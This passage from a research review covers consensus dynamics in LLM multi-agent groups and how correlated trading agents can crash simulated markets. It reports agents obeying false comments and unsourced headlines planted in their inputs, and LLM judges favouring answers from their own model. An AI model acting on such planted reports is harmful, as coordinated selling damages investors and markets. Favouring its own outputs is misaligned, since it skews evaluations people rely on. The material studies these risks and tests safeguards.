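For example, let λz = 1 and h = 0.1. At T = 1.5, an agent alone would favour one answer by 53 to 47, and the group settles at about 60 to 40. At T = 0.5, an agent alone would favour that answer by 60 to 40, and the group settles at 99 to 1.

Okawa tested eleven models on questions without a correct answer, such as choosing between the symbols O and I, or assigning a task to Jane or John. Okawa varied the temperature, and also varied each agent's bias by making one answer artificially more likely. In groups of about eleven, even weakly biased agents agreed almost unanimously at low temperatures, but not at higher ones. Agreement changed steeply with temperature, but without a sharp threshold. Okawa's theory predicts this blurring because random fluctuations in m are on the order of 1/√z, where z is the number of other agents each agent reads. For an agent that reads ten others,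 this is about 0.3.

More realistic tasks gave similar results. Ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents built investment portfolios, and groups of six GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 agents judged which of two chatbot answers was better. At T = 0.1, the groups reached a biased consensus within one or two rounds. The portfolios concentrated on American shares, and the judges favoured answers written by their own model. At T = 0.8 and above, the initial bias had less effect.

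The experiments support the general picture better than the exact formula. Lowering T also sharpens each agent's own preference, so stronger agreement alone does not show that the agents influence one another. The fitted conformity of the GPT models was negative.

It is also unclear how the sampling temperature T affects the majority force. If the force were proportional to 1/T, raising T from 0.2 to 1.0 would cut it to a fifth, but De Marzo and colleagues found no substantial change over that range. Their agents were shown the names in a new random arrangement at each step, and sensitivity to this arrangement may have been the main source of noise. If so, making a model's sampling more random would do little to prevent agreement.

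The two theories also differ on the effect of group size. In Okawa's formula, the influence of the other agents adds up, so the force grows in proportion to the number of agents that each one reads. When Okawa let agents read fewer of the others, consensus weakened as predicted. But De Marzo measured the force over a much wider range of sizes and found that it fell, stayed level or rose slightly as groups grew. Okawa's formula therefore predicts poorly for groups of hundreds.

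### Mixing different agents

If the agents differ, the group's response is the average of their separate curves:

m_new = average of tanh[(λ_i z m + h_i)/T].

Suppose half the agents choose yes 73% of the time when they are alone, and the other half choose no 73% of the time. When the group is evenly split, each half is on a flatter part of its response curve, so a small majority changes fewer choices than it would among neutral agents. The critical value of λz/T therefore rises from 1 to 1.27. At 1.2, identical neutral agents would settle at m = 0.66, while the mixed group stays evenly split. Diverse preferences raise the threshold, as a spread of natural frequencies does for Kuramoto oscillators.

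Whether diversity keeps a group from settling on one answer depends on how the agents differ. If neutral agents differ only in how strongly they conform, order still appears when their average λz/T exceeds 1, so this variety gives no protection. Biases give no protection either if all the agents lean the same way, because they do not cancel.

Okawa tested the effect of mixing models in groups of three agents at T = 1.2. As the artificial bias varied, groups of three copies of one model (GPT-4.1, Llama 405B or DeepSeek V3) reached average values of m between −0.7 and 0.5. Groups with one agent from each model stayed between −0.5 and 0.2. Okawa had estimated each model's conformity and bias from the single-model groups alone, and the averaged equation closely predicted the results for the mixed groups. This is good evidence for the equation, though only for very small groups.

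In the investment and judging tasks, Okawa used one model but mixed temperatures between 1.3 and 1.7, which reduced bias and improved performance. The equation hardly explains this result, because for a yes/no choice such a narrow spread changes the group's average response by at most about 0.003 per round. The improvement in investment returns was also measured over only five weeks of share prices.

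### When group size changes the answer

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied agents that never see the whole group. Agents meet two at a time, and each chooses one of two words, gaining 100 points if the words match and losing 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters. The researchers tested four models on eleven word pairs, and all the agents in a group ran on the same model.

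Nearly all the groups reached agreement, but their size affected which word they chose. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" agreed on "African" in 59.9% of runs with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with a hundred and practically all with a thousand. The size at which the outcome became certain varied between models, and between word pairs for the same model, from two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White".

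Group size can also reverse which answer wins. A single Llama agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tend to settle on "gay". An agent's preference before it has any memory does not determine how it responds after a few encounters, and the group's choice depends on those later responses. Testing one agent, or a group of five, would have wrongly predicted the choice of a larger group.

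Flint's critical size is the smallest group whose choice is certain, whereas De Marzo's is the largest group that readily becomes unanimous. The two results are compatible because De Marzo's agents read a list that grows with the group, while Flint's remember at most five encounters regardless of group size.

Large groups are more predictable because chance matters less. In a small group, a few early coincidences can fill most agents' memories with the same word. *Memetic Drift in Multi-Agent LLMs* describes a similar change as groups grow, from consensus that comes from sampling noise to consensus that follows a weak preference. Chance fluctuations shrink roughly as 1/√N. If a fluctuation one-tenth as large can tip one group towards the less favoured word, that group must be about a hundred times larger than the other before its choice is certain. This helps explain why the critical sizes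 differ so much.

Flint and colleagues could calculate the behaviour of large groups from measurements of single agents. Five encounters with two possible words on each side allow only 1,365 different memories, including shorter ones. The researchers recorded the probability of each word for every memory and simulated groups from these probabilities, without calling the language model again. The simulations closely matched groups of real agents. For very large groups, they used the equation

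dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ x_i x_j P_k(i, j),

where the sum runs over all pairs of memories i and j. Here x_k is the share of agents with memory k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j.

The equation shows whether unanimity on each word is stable. For most combinations of model and words, consensus is stable on either one word or both. If both are stable, the starting point determines which one the group reaches. The equation also explains an exception: large Llama groups choosing between "less" and "more" never agree, because neither consensus is stable. Because the equation assumes an infinite population, it cannot give the group size at which the choice becomes certain, so the researchers found that size by simulation.

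## Telling mutual influence from shared bias in language models

Predicting lockstep from coupling strength requires measuring the coupling separately from any shared bias. Two researchers published ways to do this in 2026. Cristiano De Nobili estimated both from the choices of agents in a running population. Dongxu Yang changed the opinion of an agent's neighbour and measured how far the agent's own opinion moved.

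### Fitting coupling and bias on a lattice

In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili placed copies of a small open model on a square lattice whose opposite edges join. Each agent's state was yes or no. At each step, the program picked one agent at random, gave it the states of its four nearest neighbours and asked which state it would like to have. The lattices had 10 to 35 agents per side, and the sampling temperature T ranged from 0.05 to about 3.2.

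Let k be the number of yes neighbours minus the number of no neighbours, so k is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4. De Nobili counted how often agents chose yes at each value of k and fitted

ln(odds of yes) = 2(h + Jk),

where the odds are the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. The bias h sets the odds when the neighbours are evenly split, and the coupling J sets how much each neighbour changes them. The formula is exact for an Ising magnet. For a language model it is an approximation, because the order in which the prompt lists the neighbours may also matter.

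At the lowest temperature, Llama 3.1 8B had an h of about 2.8 and a J of about 0.35. If all four neighbours say no, the log odds of a yes are 2(2.8 − 4 × 0.35) = 2.8, so the odds are e^2.8, or about 16 to 1. They rise to about 270 to 1 if the neighbours are evenly split and 4,400 to 1 if all four say yes. The neighbours change the odds a great deal, but the agent says yes at least 94% of the time whatever they say.

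The bias, 2.8, is twice as strong as the combined influence of four unanimous neighbours, 4J = 1.4. De Nobili describes the bias as about eight times the coupling, which compares it with a single neighbour, but the comparison with all four is fairer because they can act together.

This coupling, J = 0.35, would not have produced order even without the bias, because an unbiased Ising magnet on a square lattice becomes ordered only when J exceeds 0.44. In a large group where everyone reads everyone, the same response would give a majority force of 4J = 1.4 on the scale of De Marzo and colleagues, above the threshold of 1. Whether the same agents form a lasting majority could therefore depend on the network.

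### Signs of a transition without coupling

| Model | Bias h | Coupling J | Scaling exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.8 at the lowest T, then falls gradually | 0.35 at the lowest T | 1.02 ± 0.05 |
| Phi-4 Mini 3.8B | falls from 2.7 to near 0 by T = 0.3 | near 0 throughout | 1.75 ± 0.13 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.3 at T = 0.4, then falls slowly | 0.1 to 0.2, very uncertain | 2.01 ± 0.04 |

Judged only by the average choice m, the Llama and Phi populations appear to go through a phase transition. Their agents agree almost unanimously at low temperatures and much less at high ones, and m varies most in between. To check for a real transition, physicists measure how the peak of the susceptibility χ, which is N/T times the variance of |m|, grows with the side length of the lattice. The peak grows as a power of the side length. The exponent is 0 for independent agents, because the variance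 falls as 1/N and cancels the factor of N in χ, and 7/4 for the two-dimensional Ising model.

Phi-4 Mini matches the Ising value, but De Nobili considers this a coincidence. The Ising exponent comes from large patches of units that hold one another in the same state, and agents with almost no coupling cannot form such patches. Phi agents agree at low temperatures because each is biased toward yes. Their agreement drops abruptly because that bias almost disappears over a temperature range of about 0.2.

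A fading bias explains the abrupt drop but not why the peak grows with the lattice, since independent agents with a shared bias would still give an exponent of 0. The growth could come from differences between runs. If some runs settle at a higher |m| than others for any reason, the difference does not shrink on larger lattices, and it adds to χ in proportion to N, giving an exponent of 2. Chance variation among independent agents and differences between runs can together produce growth that looks like an exponent of 1.75. For example, if chance variation made up a quarter of the peak at 10 agents per side and differences between runs made up the rest, the peak would be about 4.6 times as high at 24 per side, the largest lattice used for Phi, which is the same increase that an exponent of 1.75 gives.

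Differences of this kind probably explain Mistral's exponent. To cancel the preference for yes, De Nobili swapped the words yes and no in half of the runs. If the swap changes nothing else, the two halves should be mirror images, however strong the bias. But at T = 1.2, Mistral settled at an m of about 1.0 in one half and −0.5 in the other. Pooling the halves gives |m| a variance of 0.0625 even if m doesn't fluctuate within any run. If the gap is the same on the largest lattice, of 1,225 agents, it alone would contribute 64 to a measured peak of about 80. Ordinary small fluctuations in a biased population, which is De Nobili's explanation, would give an exponent of 0.

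Swapping the words also gives simple evidence of bias. At the temperatures where χ peaked, the Llama and Phi runs with one labelling all ended on one side, and those with the other labelling all ended on the opposite side, so the agents had favoured the same word each time. If coupling alone had created the majorities, the side would have been random, and both sides should have appeared under each labelling.

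The fit is least reliable where the bias is strongest. When nearly every agent says yes, few agents have four neighbours that say no, so the data contain few of the cases needed to estimate J. An experimenter can avoid this problem by choosing what the neighbours say.

### Changing one neighbour's opinion

In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Yang gave an agent an opinion between 0 and 100 and showed it the opinion of one neighbour. Yang then varied the neighbour's opinion and fitted a line to the agent's new opinion as a function of the neighbour's. The slope of the line is the coupling gain γ. An agent with γ = 0 ignores its neighbour, and one with γ = 1 changes its opinion by as much as the neighbour's changes. A constant bias raises or lowers the whole line without changing its slope.

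The gain was 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.28 for Qwen3.7 Max, 0.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.18 for GPT-5.5 and 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8. If the neighbour's opinion rises by 20 points, DeepSeek's rises by almost 9 points and Claude's by 3. With twenty repetitions, the uncertainty was about ±0.01, and paraphrasing the prompt made little difference. When the agent held a strong opinion and the neighbour was hostile, none of the five models moved away from the neighbour.

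Yang also replaced the neighbour with a number that the prompt did not attribute to anyone. The models moved about as far. DeepSeek's gain was 0.50 for the unattributed number and 0.47 for a neighbour, and Claude's was 0.09 and 0.11 respectively. The gain therefore measures how much weight a model gives to a number in its prompt, whatever the source, and would describe the response to a shared forecast equally well.

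### Averaging or a built-in answer

Agents that influence one another may still end up at an answer the model would have given anyway. To test for this, Yang starts groups at different average opinions and compares where they finish. If each agent also moves towards a built-in answer p, the theory gives

final average = (1 − κ) × starting average + κp.

The group averages its members' opinions and keeps its starting average if κ = 0, but finishes at p wherever it started if κ = 1. In Yang's model, κ = η/(1 − γ), where η is the pull of the built-in answer in each round. Stronger coupling therefore gives the built-in answer more weight. With η = 0.1, for example, κ is 0.12 at Claude's gain and 0.18 at DeepSeek's.

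On four debatable issues, such as remote work and nuclear power, the groups finished within about 1.5 points of their starting average. On the claim that the Earth is flat, groups of Claude or GPT agents finished 46 points below their starting average and DeepSeek groups 18 points below, while Gemini groups hardly moved. The built-in answer to that claim is at the bottom of the scale, so Yang also tested facts with answers nearer the middle. Qwen groups finished near 71, the percentage of the Earth's surface that is water, whether they started at 15 or 90. DeepSeek and Gemini groups stayed near their starting average, even when it was far from the truth.

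A short experiment can miss a slow drift towards a model's built-in answer. Yang found that Claude and GPT agents hold on to their latest opinion and give almost no weight to their first one. If such agents move 5% of the way towards a built-in answer each round, a group keeps 81% of its initial distance from that answer after four rounds but only 13% after forty. Yang's groups ran for only a few rounds, so some that seemed to average their opinions might have drifted towards a built-in answer later.

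Comparing parallel populations can also separate mutual influence from shared bias, without fitting a formula. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked agents to recommend unfamiliar songs from their titles and lyrics. For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents chose without information about the others, while agents in 16 separate populations of 720 saw how many recommendations each song already had. Shared taste should favour the same songs in every population, but mutual influence can amplify chance early recommendations, so that different songs become popular in each.

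When agents chose independently, random halves of the population gave each song nearly the same share of recommendations. For every model, the shares differed much more between populations whose agents saw the counts. With songs listed in order of popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did, also for every model. These results are strong evidence of mutual influence, but they don't provide a coupling strength to use in an equation.

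### From one neighbour to a group

Yang also measured the group pull, which is how far an agent moves towards a group whose written opinions centre on a different value from its own. Yang then had six copies of a model discuss a question in writing. The table compares both measurements with how far apart the agents' opinions were when the discussions ended.

| Model | Gain γ, one neighbour's number | Pull of a written group | Final spread of opinions |
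|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.28 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.0 |

Claude and GPT agents converged, although they had the lowest gains, and agents from the other three models stayed split. Judging by γ, DeepSeek agents should have converged most readily and Claude agents least. The group pull correctly predicted which models would converge, including in groups of ten and in networks where each agent read only two or four others, although with two neighbours even Claude and GPT agents converged only partly.

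Yang repeated the measurements on eleven open models. Across all sixteen models, the correlation between group pull and final spread was r = −0.70, so agents in groups with a stronger pull usually finished closer together. This correlation accounts for about half of the variation in final spread. Mixtral 8x22B was an exception, with a strong group pull but agents that stayed apart.

The evidence that γ ranks groups backwards is weaker. Across the 15 models with both measurements, γ and group pull had a rank correlation of −0.48, which would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The two measurements also differ in both format and group size. Replacing the single neighbour's number with a written argument raised GPT's gain from 0.18 to 0.35 and lowered DeepSeek's from 0.43 to 0.27, so the change in format alone reversed their order. Increasing the group from one neighbour to five, each giving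 a number, raised the gain from 0.15 to 0.42 for Claude and from 0.18 to 0.67 for GPT.

If the reversal is real, it conflicts with an assumption of both the Kuramoto model and the magnet model, that the influences of different units add or average. Under that assumption, an agent that moves towards one neighbour must also move towards five neighbours who share that neighbour's opinion. Yang proves this for a wide class of models. DeepSeek agents, however, moved readily towards one neighbour but hardly at all towards a written group.

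In *Same Contacts, Different Rooms*, Gu, Cao and Zhu (2026) tested the assumption on six small open models and 14 debate topics, using written arguments throughout. For each agent, they measured how much a single opponent or ally changed its log-odds of supporting a motion, then tried to predict its response in meetings of three and five. Adding up the separate effects overestimated the influence of these larger meetings for most models. In a separate experiment, four peers had only 1.16 to 1.28 times the influence of two.

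Once Gu and colleagues allowed for this weakening, the one-on-one measurements worked well for some models. For LFM2.5 1.2B, they explained 76% of the effect of changing who met whom in groups of three. But when the researchers merged groups of three into groups of five, no simple rule predicted the results for Phi-4 Mini or Qwen3.5 4B appreciably better than assuming no change. In all six models, the merger moved support towards the initial majority, by 1.7 percentage points on average, even though every pair met as often as before. Knowing who reads whom, and how often, is therefore not always enough to predict how a group will behave.

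### How far a measured coupling carries over

De Nobili's three models have between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the prompt gave no reason to prefer either state. In preliminary tests, other prompts greatly changed the balance between J and h. The task can matter too. Phi-4 Mini had almost no coupling on the lattice, but when Gu and colleagues showed it six opposing arguments, its log-odds shifted by 2.3, a tenfold change in the odds. The lattice result therefore describes how Phi-4 Mini responds to bare labels and does not show that it is unaffected by other agents in general.

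Yang used much larger models, but in groups of only six to ten, and the tasks involved giving opinions on a numerical scale. Agents that choose actions or remember earlier rounds might respond differently. The source of a message can also matter. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites evidence that models agree more often with peers that share their assigned persona.

A model's response also depends on which answer the others give. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked six newer models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, to choose a missing word in a sentence. Each model first answered a hundred times alone. They then told it that other participants had all chosen the word it favoured less. If the model often chose both words on its own, one other participant raised the share of the less favoured word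 by 22 percentage points and ten raised it by 49, with little change between five and ten. If the less favoured word had a very different meaning from the model's favourite, the shift was zero.

A fixed coupling could produce part of this pattern. If a model would choose a far-fetched word once in 10,000 trials, multiplying its odds by 50 raises the probability to only about half a percent, too little to notice in a hundred trials. The zero result may reflect a strong bias rather than no coupling. But a fixed influence per participant would not explain why ten participants had about the same effect as five.

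Some measurements carry over from one task to another. Okawa found that a model's fitted conformity was similar whether it chose between symbols or assigned tasks to Jane or John, although its bias differed. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) went further. It fitted coupling and bias to groups of 32 agents and tested the result on new questions. The agents exchanged written messages about mathematics or politics, and the prompt presented each neighbour as friendly or unfriendly.

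A version with one coupling strength for all neighbours sometimes predicted an agent's next answer no better than chance. In that version, unfriendly neighbours repelled as strongly as friendly ones attracted, which was usually not true of the agents. With separate strengths for friendly and unfriendly neighbours, accuracy was 75% to 86%, and it was almost as high on communication networks not used for fitting. Accuracy was lower, at 61% to 77%, when all eight rounds were predicted from the initial opinions alone. A newly fitted version also worked for a group of 64 agents, half of them GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek V4 Flash.

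El and colleagues also calculated a critical noise level for these groups by increasing the noise in simulations of the fitted equation. All of the groups were on the ordered side of that level. Nobody has yet made real agents noisier to see whether their agreement breaks down there.

Given these results, one number measured once for each model is unlikely to predict how its copies behave together. A fitted coupling can be useful for new questions and networks if the model, message format and kind of decision stay the same. Forecasting the behaviour of several hundred coding assistants would therefore require testing a single assistant with the messages it will actually read.

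## Trading agents that read the same information

Trading agents can influence one another without exchanging messages, because their orders move a price that all of them read. They also read much of the same news, so a false headline can be a shared input to all of them before their orders couple them through the price. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that Robinhood, an American broker, was already offering such agents to its customers, who choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

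### Averaging correlated actions

Suppose N agents each decide how much to buy or sell, and part of each decision has nothing to do with what the asset is worth. Let σ² be the variance of that part. If the agents err independently, their errors partly cancel and the average error has a variance of σ²/N. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the sum of all the errors contains N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives

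variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding agents shrinks (1 − ρ)σ²/N towards zero but leaves ρσ², the variance floor, unchanged. The effective number of agents is the number of independent agents whose average would vary just as much. It is σ² divided by the variance above, or

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ),

and it can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Agents N | Effective number, ρ = 0.1 | Effective number, ρ = 0.48 | Effective number, ρ = 0.7 |
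|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

A market price responds to the total of all orders, so correlated errors can move it much more than independent ones. If each agent's error has standard deviation σ, the errors of 100 independent agents typically add up to 10σ. With a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.48, they add up to about 70σ.

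### How alike the models are

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Jillian Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 market situations. These varied in the gap between the price and the asset's true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. The researchers averaged five answers per model and situation, subtracted the part of each model's trading that the gap explained, and compared the remainders. The variance of the remainder was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over more models could not reduce it below 0.010. The ratio of these variances gives ρ = 0.48, so averaging over even a large number of such traders reduces the variance only about as much as averaging over two independent ones.

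That figure is for different models, and copies of one model probably agree more. But averaging five answers removes much of the sampling noise, so single answers would be less correlated. The remainder also includes sensible responses to the trend or to analysts, so it is not all error.

More capable models were more alike, with capability measured by a pair's average score on MMLU-Pro, a general exam. Across the 21 pairs of models, that score and whether both models came from the same company together explained 58% of the variation in correlation, but the company made no significant difference. Each model appears in six pairs, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 21 independent pairs.

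*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten agents provided about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. The effective number of independent agents stayed between 1.41 and 1.48 as the group grew from 5 agents to 40, close to what the formula predicts, and no group was more accurate than a single agent. Copies that answered separately, without seeing a price, had an average correlation of 0.68 across four models, so most of the agreement came from shared bias.

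Raising the sampling temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54, and the correlation between different models was 0.40. Training a model to give answers people prefer raised the correlation, in one case from 0.56 to 0.80. Begin and colleagues used questions about common misconceptions, to which models may give unusually similar answers.

Spiro (2026) reports a higher figure in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 real events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The method inflates this number because Spiro subtracts the same outcome from every model's forecast. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors.

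### Sound information and false information

Correlated traders can improve a market. Ross and colleagues simulated the trading of one asset for 100 rounds. Its true value was 100 at first, rose to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. The language-model traders saw the price, their own cash and holdings, and a noisy estimate of the true value. The other participants were noise traders, who bought and sold at random, and a market maker, who quoted prices at which everyone could trade. After each round, the price changed by

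δ × (shares bought − shares sold)/N,

where N is the number of traders and δ measures how easily orders move the price.

As language models replaced noise traders, the average gap between the price and the true value shrank steadily for all three models tested. With no noise traders left, it was 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The order matches how strongly each model traded on a given gap. Here the models agreed on something true, and their trades moved the price towards it.

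In the last experiment, every trader also read eight comments per round. When the comments were mixed, ordinary market talk, every order from a language model pushed the price towards the true value. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 68% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's did so when all eight comments falsely claimed that the estimate of the true value was 25% to 30% too high. The pricing error rose with the share of language models and reached five to seven times the level of a market with only noise traders. The false comments also told traders to use the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures how readily models follow instructions in what they read.

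Using more model providers does not help if all their models receive the same false report. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated agents that manage savings for many clients and made them all misread the news in the same way. Prices fell by about 1.2% when one provider dominated and 1.3% when ten providers had equal shares. Diversity helped when only one provider's agents misread the news. Prices then fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of clients, but by 0.19% if it served 10%.

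### Why a threshold requires feedback

None of the effects described so far produces a threshold. The variance floor rises in proportion to ρ, and false commentary does more damage as more traders read it. Even perfectly correlated agents push the price only once if they ignore the fall they cause.

A threshold can arise if agents sell because the price has fallen. If a fall of 1% leads to sales that lower the price by a further κ%, the total fall is 1/(1 − κ)% and the threshold is κ = 1, as for data centres that disconnect when the voltage rises. For trading agents, Kohli derives

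κ = πελα/D,

where α is the share of the market that the agents hold, π is the fraction of that holding under a rule that sells into falls, and ε is how strongly the rule responds. The ratio λ/D is how far a given sale moves the price, with D standing for the depth of the market, or its capacity to absorb orders. The critical share is therefore

α* = D/(πελ).

A market half as deep reaches its threshold with half as many agents.

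This assumes that every further sale moves the price equally far. Studies of large orders generally find that an order's effect on the price grows with the square root of its size, so selling four times as much moves the price only twice as far. In that case κ falls as the selling grows, and a cascade stops by itself. Kohli's main simulation used the square-root rule and had no critical share. Kohli measured extreme falls by the size of agent-caused fall that only 1% of five-day periods exceeded. This grew smoothly with the agents' share of the market, from 0.6% at a 1% share to 1.4% at 5% and 2.2% at 15%.

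These market-wide falls came mainly from automatic rules that cut risk everywhere at once, rather than from shared opinions. Agents that agree about which shares are attractive mostly move money from one share to another. Spreading out the rules' trigger settings, selling more slowly and limiting the agents' total trading reduced extreme falls by 63%, but using more providers had no effect.

### How many agents it takes to crash a simulated market

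During a real crash, liquidity often shrinks, so each sale moves the price further than it would on a calm day. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) simulated this effect in a market for a single share, using agents whose decisions they had measured beforehand.

In one experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash each responded to 108 market situations, three times each, while holding 300 shares. When the prompt included an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company, DeepSeek and Gemini always sold and Luna sold in 77% of cases, and the models sold all or nearly all of their shares. Without the report, the models behaved differently from one another. Luna never traded, while DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% in five minutes and its position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall,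 though it sometimes sold if its position was losing money.

In the simulated market, the share is worth $100. The price changes every second by

λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + a little noise.

The price impact λ starts at $0.0004 per share and rises up to fivefold if the past minute was volatile. Value traders supply liquidity by buying 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. Each agent manages 300 shares and decides once every four minutes, at staggered times. If it sells, it sells everything in one order. The false report reaches 14 out of 15 agents.

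The price rule used by Ross and colleagues divides the orders by the number of traders, much as the Kuramoto model divides the coupling by N. There is no such division here, so each additional agent adds its full order, just as each additional router lengthened a cluster's busy period. There can therefore be a critical number of agents.

Wang and Saxena define a crash as a fall of at least 5%. The table compares their results for DeepSeek agents with a simple estimate from the market rule. If 14 in 15 of N agents have read the report and each of those sells 300 shares within four minutes, together they sell about 1.17N shares a second. The value traders buy at that rate when the price is about 0.015N dollars too low.

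| Agents | Estimated average fall | Runs with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5% | 2% |
| 150 | 2.2% | 30% |
| 200 | 2.9% | 92% |
| 300 | 4.4% | 100% |
| 400 | 5.8% | 100% |

The estimated fall grows in proportion to the number of agents and passes 5% at about 340, but 200 are nearly always enough because orders of 300 shares arrive unevenly. Several in quick succession push the price down before the value traders can respond, and the resulting volatility makes each later order move the price more. When Wang and Saxena kept λ constant, 200 agents never crashed the market, though 400 always did. Splitting each sale into four smaller orders also prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400.

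The headline crash is therefore mainly a response to a shared input. Each agent would sell regardless of what the others did, and the threshold is the amount of selling the market can absorb in four minutes. Shrinking liquidity lowers that threshold and makes the transition from rare to certain crashes steeper.

Coupling through the price matters more in a test without any headline. An outside seller sells 120,000 shares in ten minutes, which lowers the price by 2.6% if there are no agents. Luna agents don't change this drop because they ignore price movements. DeepSeek agents sell as the price falls, which causes a crash in 32% of runs with 200 agents and 94% with 300. This feedback depends heavily on liquidity. With constant λ, even 400 agents deepen the fall to only 4.3% on average, and with twice as many value traders they deepen it from 1.3% to 2.2%.

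Measurements of single agents were enough to predict what a population would do in this market. To check this, Wang and Saxena had Luna make each agent's decisions after the headline, in over 10,000 separate calls. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in all 5 runs with 400, exactly as often as in the runs that used the measured probabilities. The agents on the circle were harder to predict, but they had to respond to complicated arrangements of other agents, while most of the market agents only had to react to one headline.

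### What raises the threshold

Mixing the three models hardly reduced crashes. With equal numbers of each, the market still crashed in 92% of runs with 200 agents, because all three models sell when they read the headline. Giving the agents five investing styles helped more, since buy-and-hold and value investors kept their shares. The market then crashed in only 4% of runs with 200 agents, but in all runs with 400. Differences in timing raised the threshold further. When each agent made decisions on its own cycle of one to ten minutes, the market crashed in 13% of runs with 400 agents and 97% of runs with 600.

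Model diversity can matter more for other false reports. Wang and Saxena also tested hoaxes that had moved real markets, including a 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account and a 2023 false report of an explosion at the Pentagon. DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold, while Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 cases, usually because the report needed confirmation.

They then tried several safeguards with 400 agents. One freezes new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without waiting for a language model to respond. Another stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% and limits it to 300 shares. The last requires a second source before an agent may act on a headline. The table shows the average deepest fall with DeepSeek agents. The larger outside sale is 220,000 shares in five minutes.

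| | False headline | Outside sale | Larger outside sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without safeguards | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Orders freeze after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents stop after a 3% loss | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source required | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |

Requiring a second source removes the false input but doesn't stop agents from selling in response to prices. The freeze works in all three cases because it interrupts the orders themselves. However, it also halts 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times per calm hour, and Gemini agents 2.4 times.

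A stop-loss, which sells shares automatically once a loss reaches a set level, made price falls far worse. When every agent's limit was 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past the limit. An agent that reaches its loss limit should therefore stop trading and keep its shares.

The trading pause that American exchanges use for large stocks did not start in any of 300 headline runs. It starts when the price moves 5% away from its average over the previous five minutes. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

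### Evidence from real markets

Both markets are simulated, and their numbers depend on assumptions about liquidity. The thresholds of 200 to 300 agents apply to a thinly traded share. In markets two to ten times deeper, the number needed rose roughly in proportion, so a market five times as deep required about 1,500 agents. By September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena, Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts in which agents trade. About 1% of those accounts would be enough for the market five times as deep, but they would all have to hold the same share and sell it within minutes.

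Both mechanisms have appeared in real markets without language models. The 2013 Associated Press hoax erased about $136 billion of market value within minutes as automated systems acted on one headline. Kohli notes that in the crash of October 1987, $60 billion to $90 billion of shares were managed by formulas that sold as prices fell.

The evidence about language models is less direct. ChatGPT outages briefly remove an information source that many investors share, so researchers can study how trading changes without it. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* reports that private investors' trading volume was 5.6% lower during outages and their number of trades 6.3% lower. In another study, described by Singapore Management University, outages reduced total trading volume by roughly 10% of its average. These results show that many investors rely on the same tool, but we can't tell from lower volume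 whether they had been buying and selling the same things. Testing that requires comparing how similar their trades are during outages and at other times.

In a CUHK Business School report on research into what investors ask AI tools, one of the researchers concludes that the answers mostly echo existing market sentiment. If many people act on those answers, they could still push a price up. Spiro looked for a similar influence on human forecasters, using 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The forecasts did not move detectably towards the models' answers after Spiro accounted for forecasts and answers both moving towards the truth. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated.

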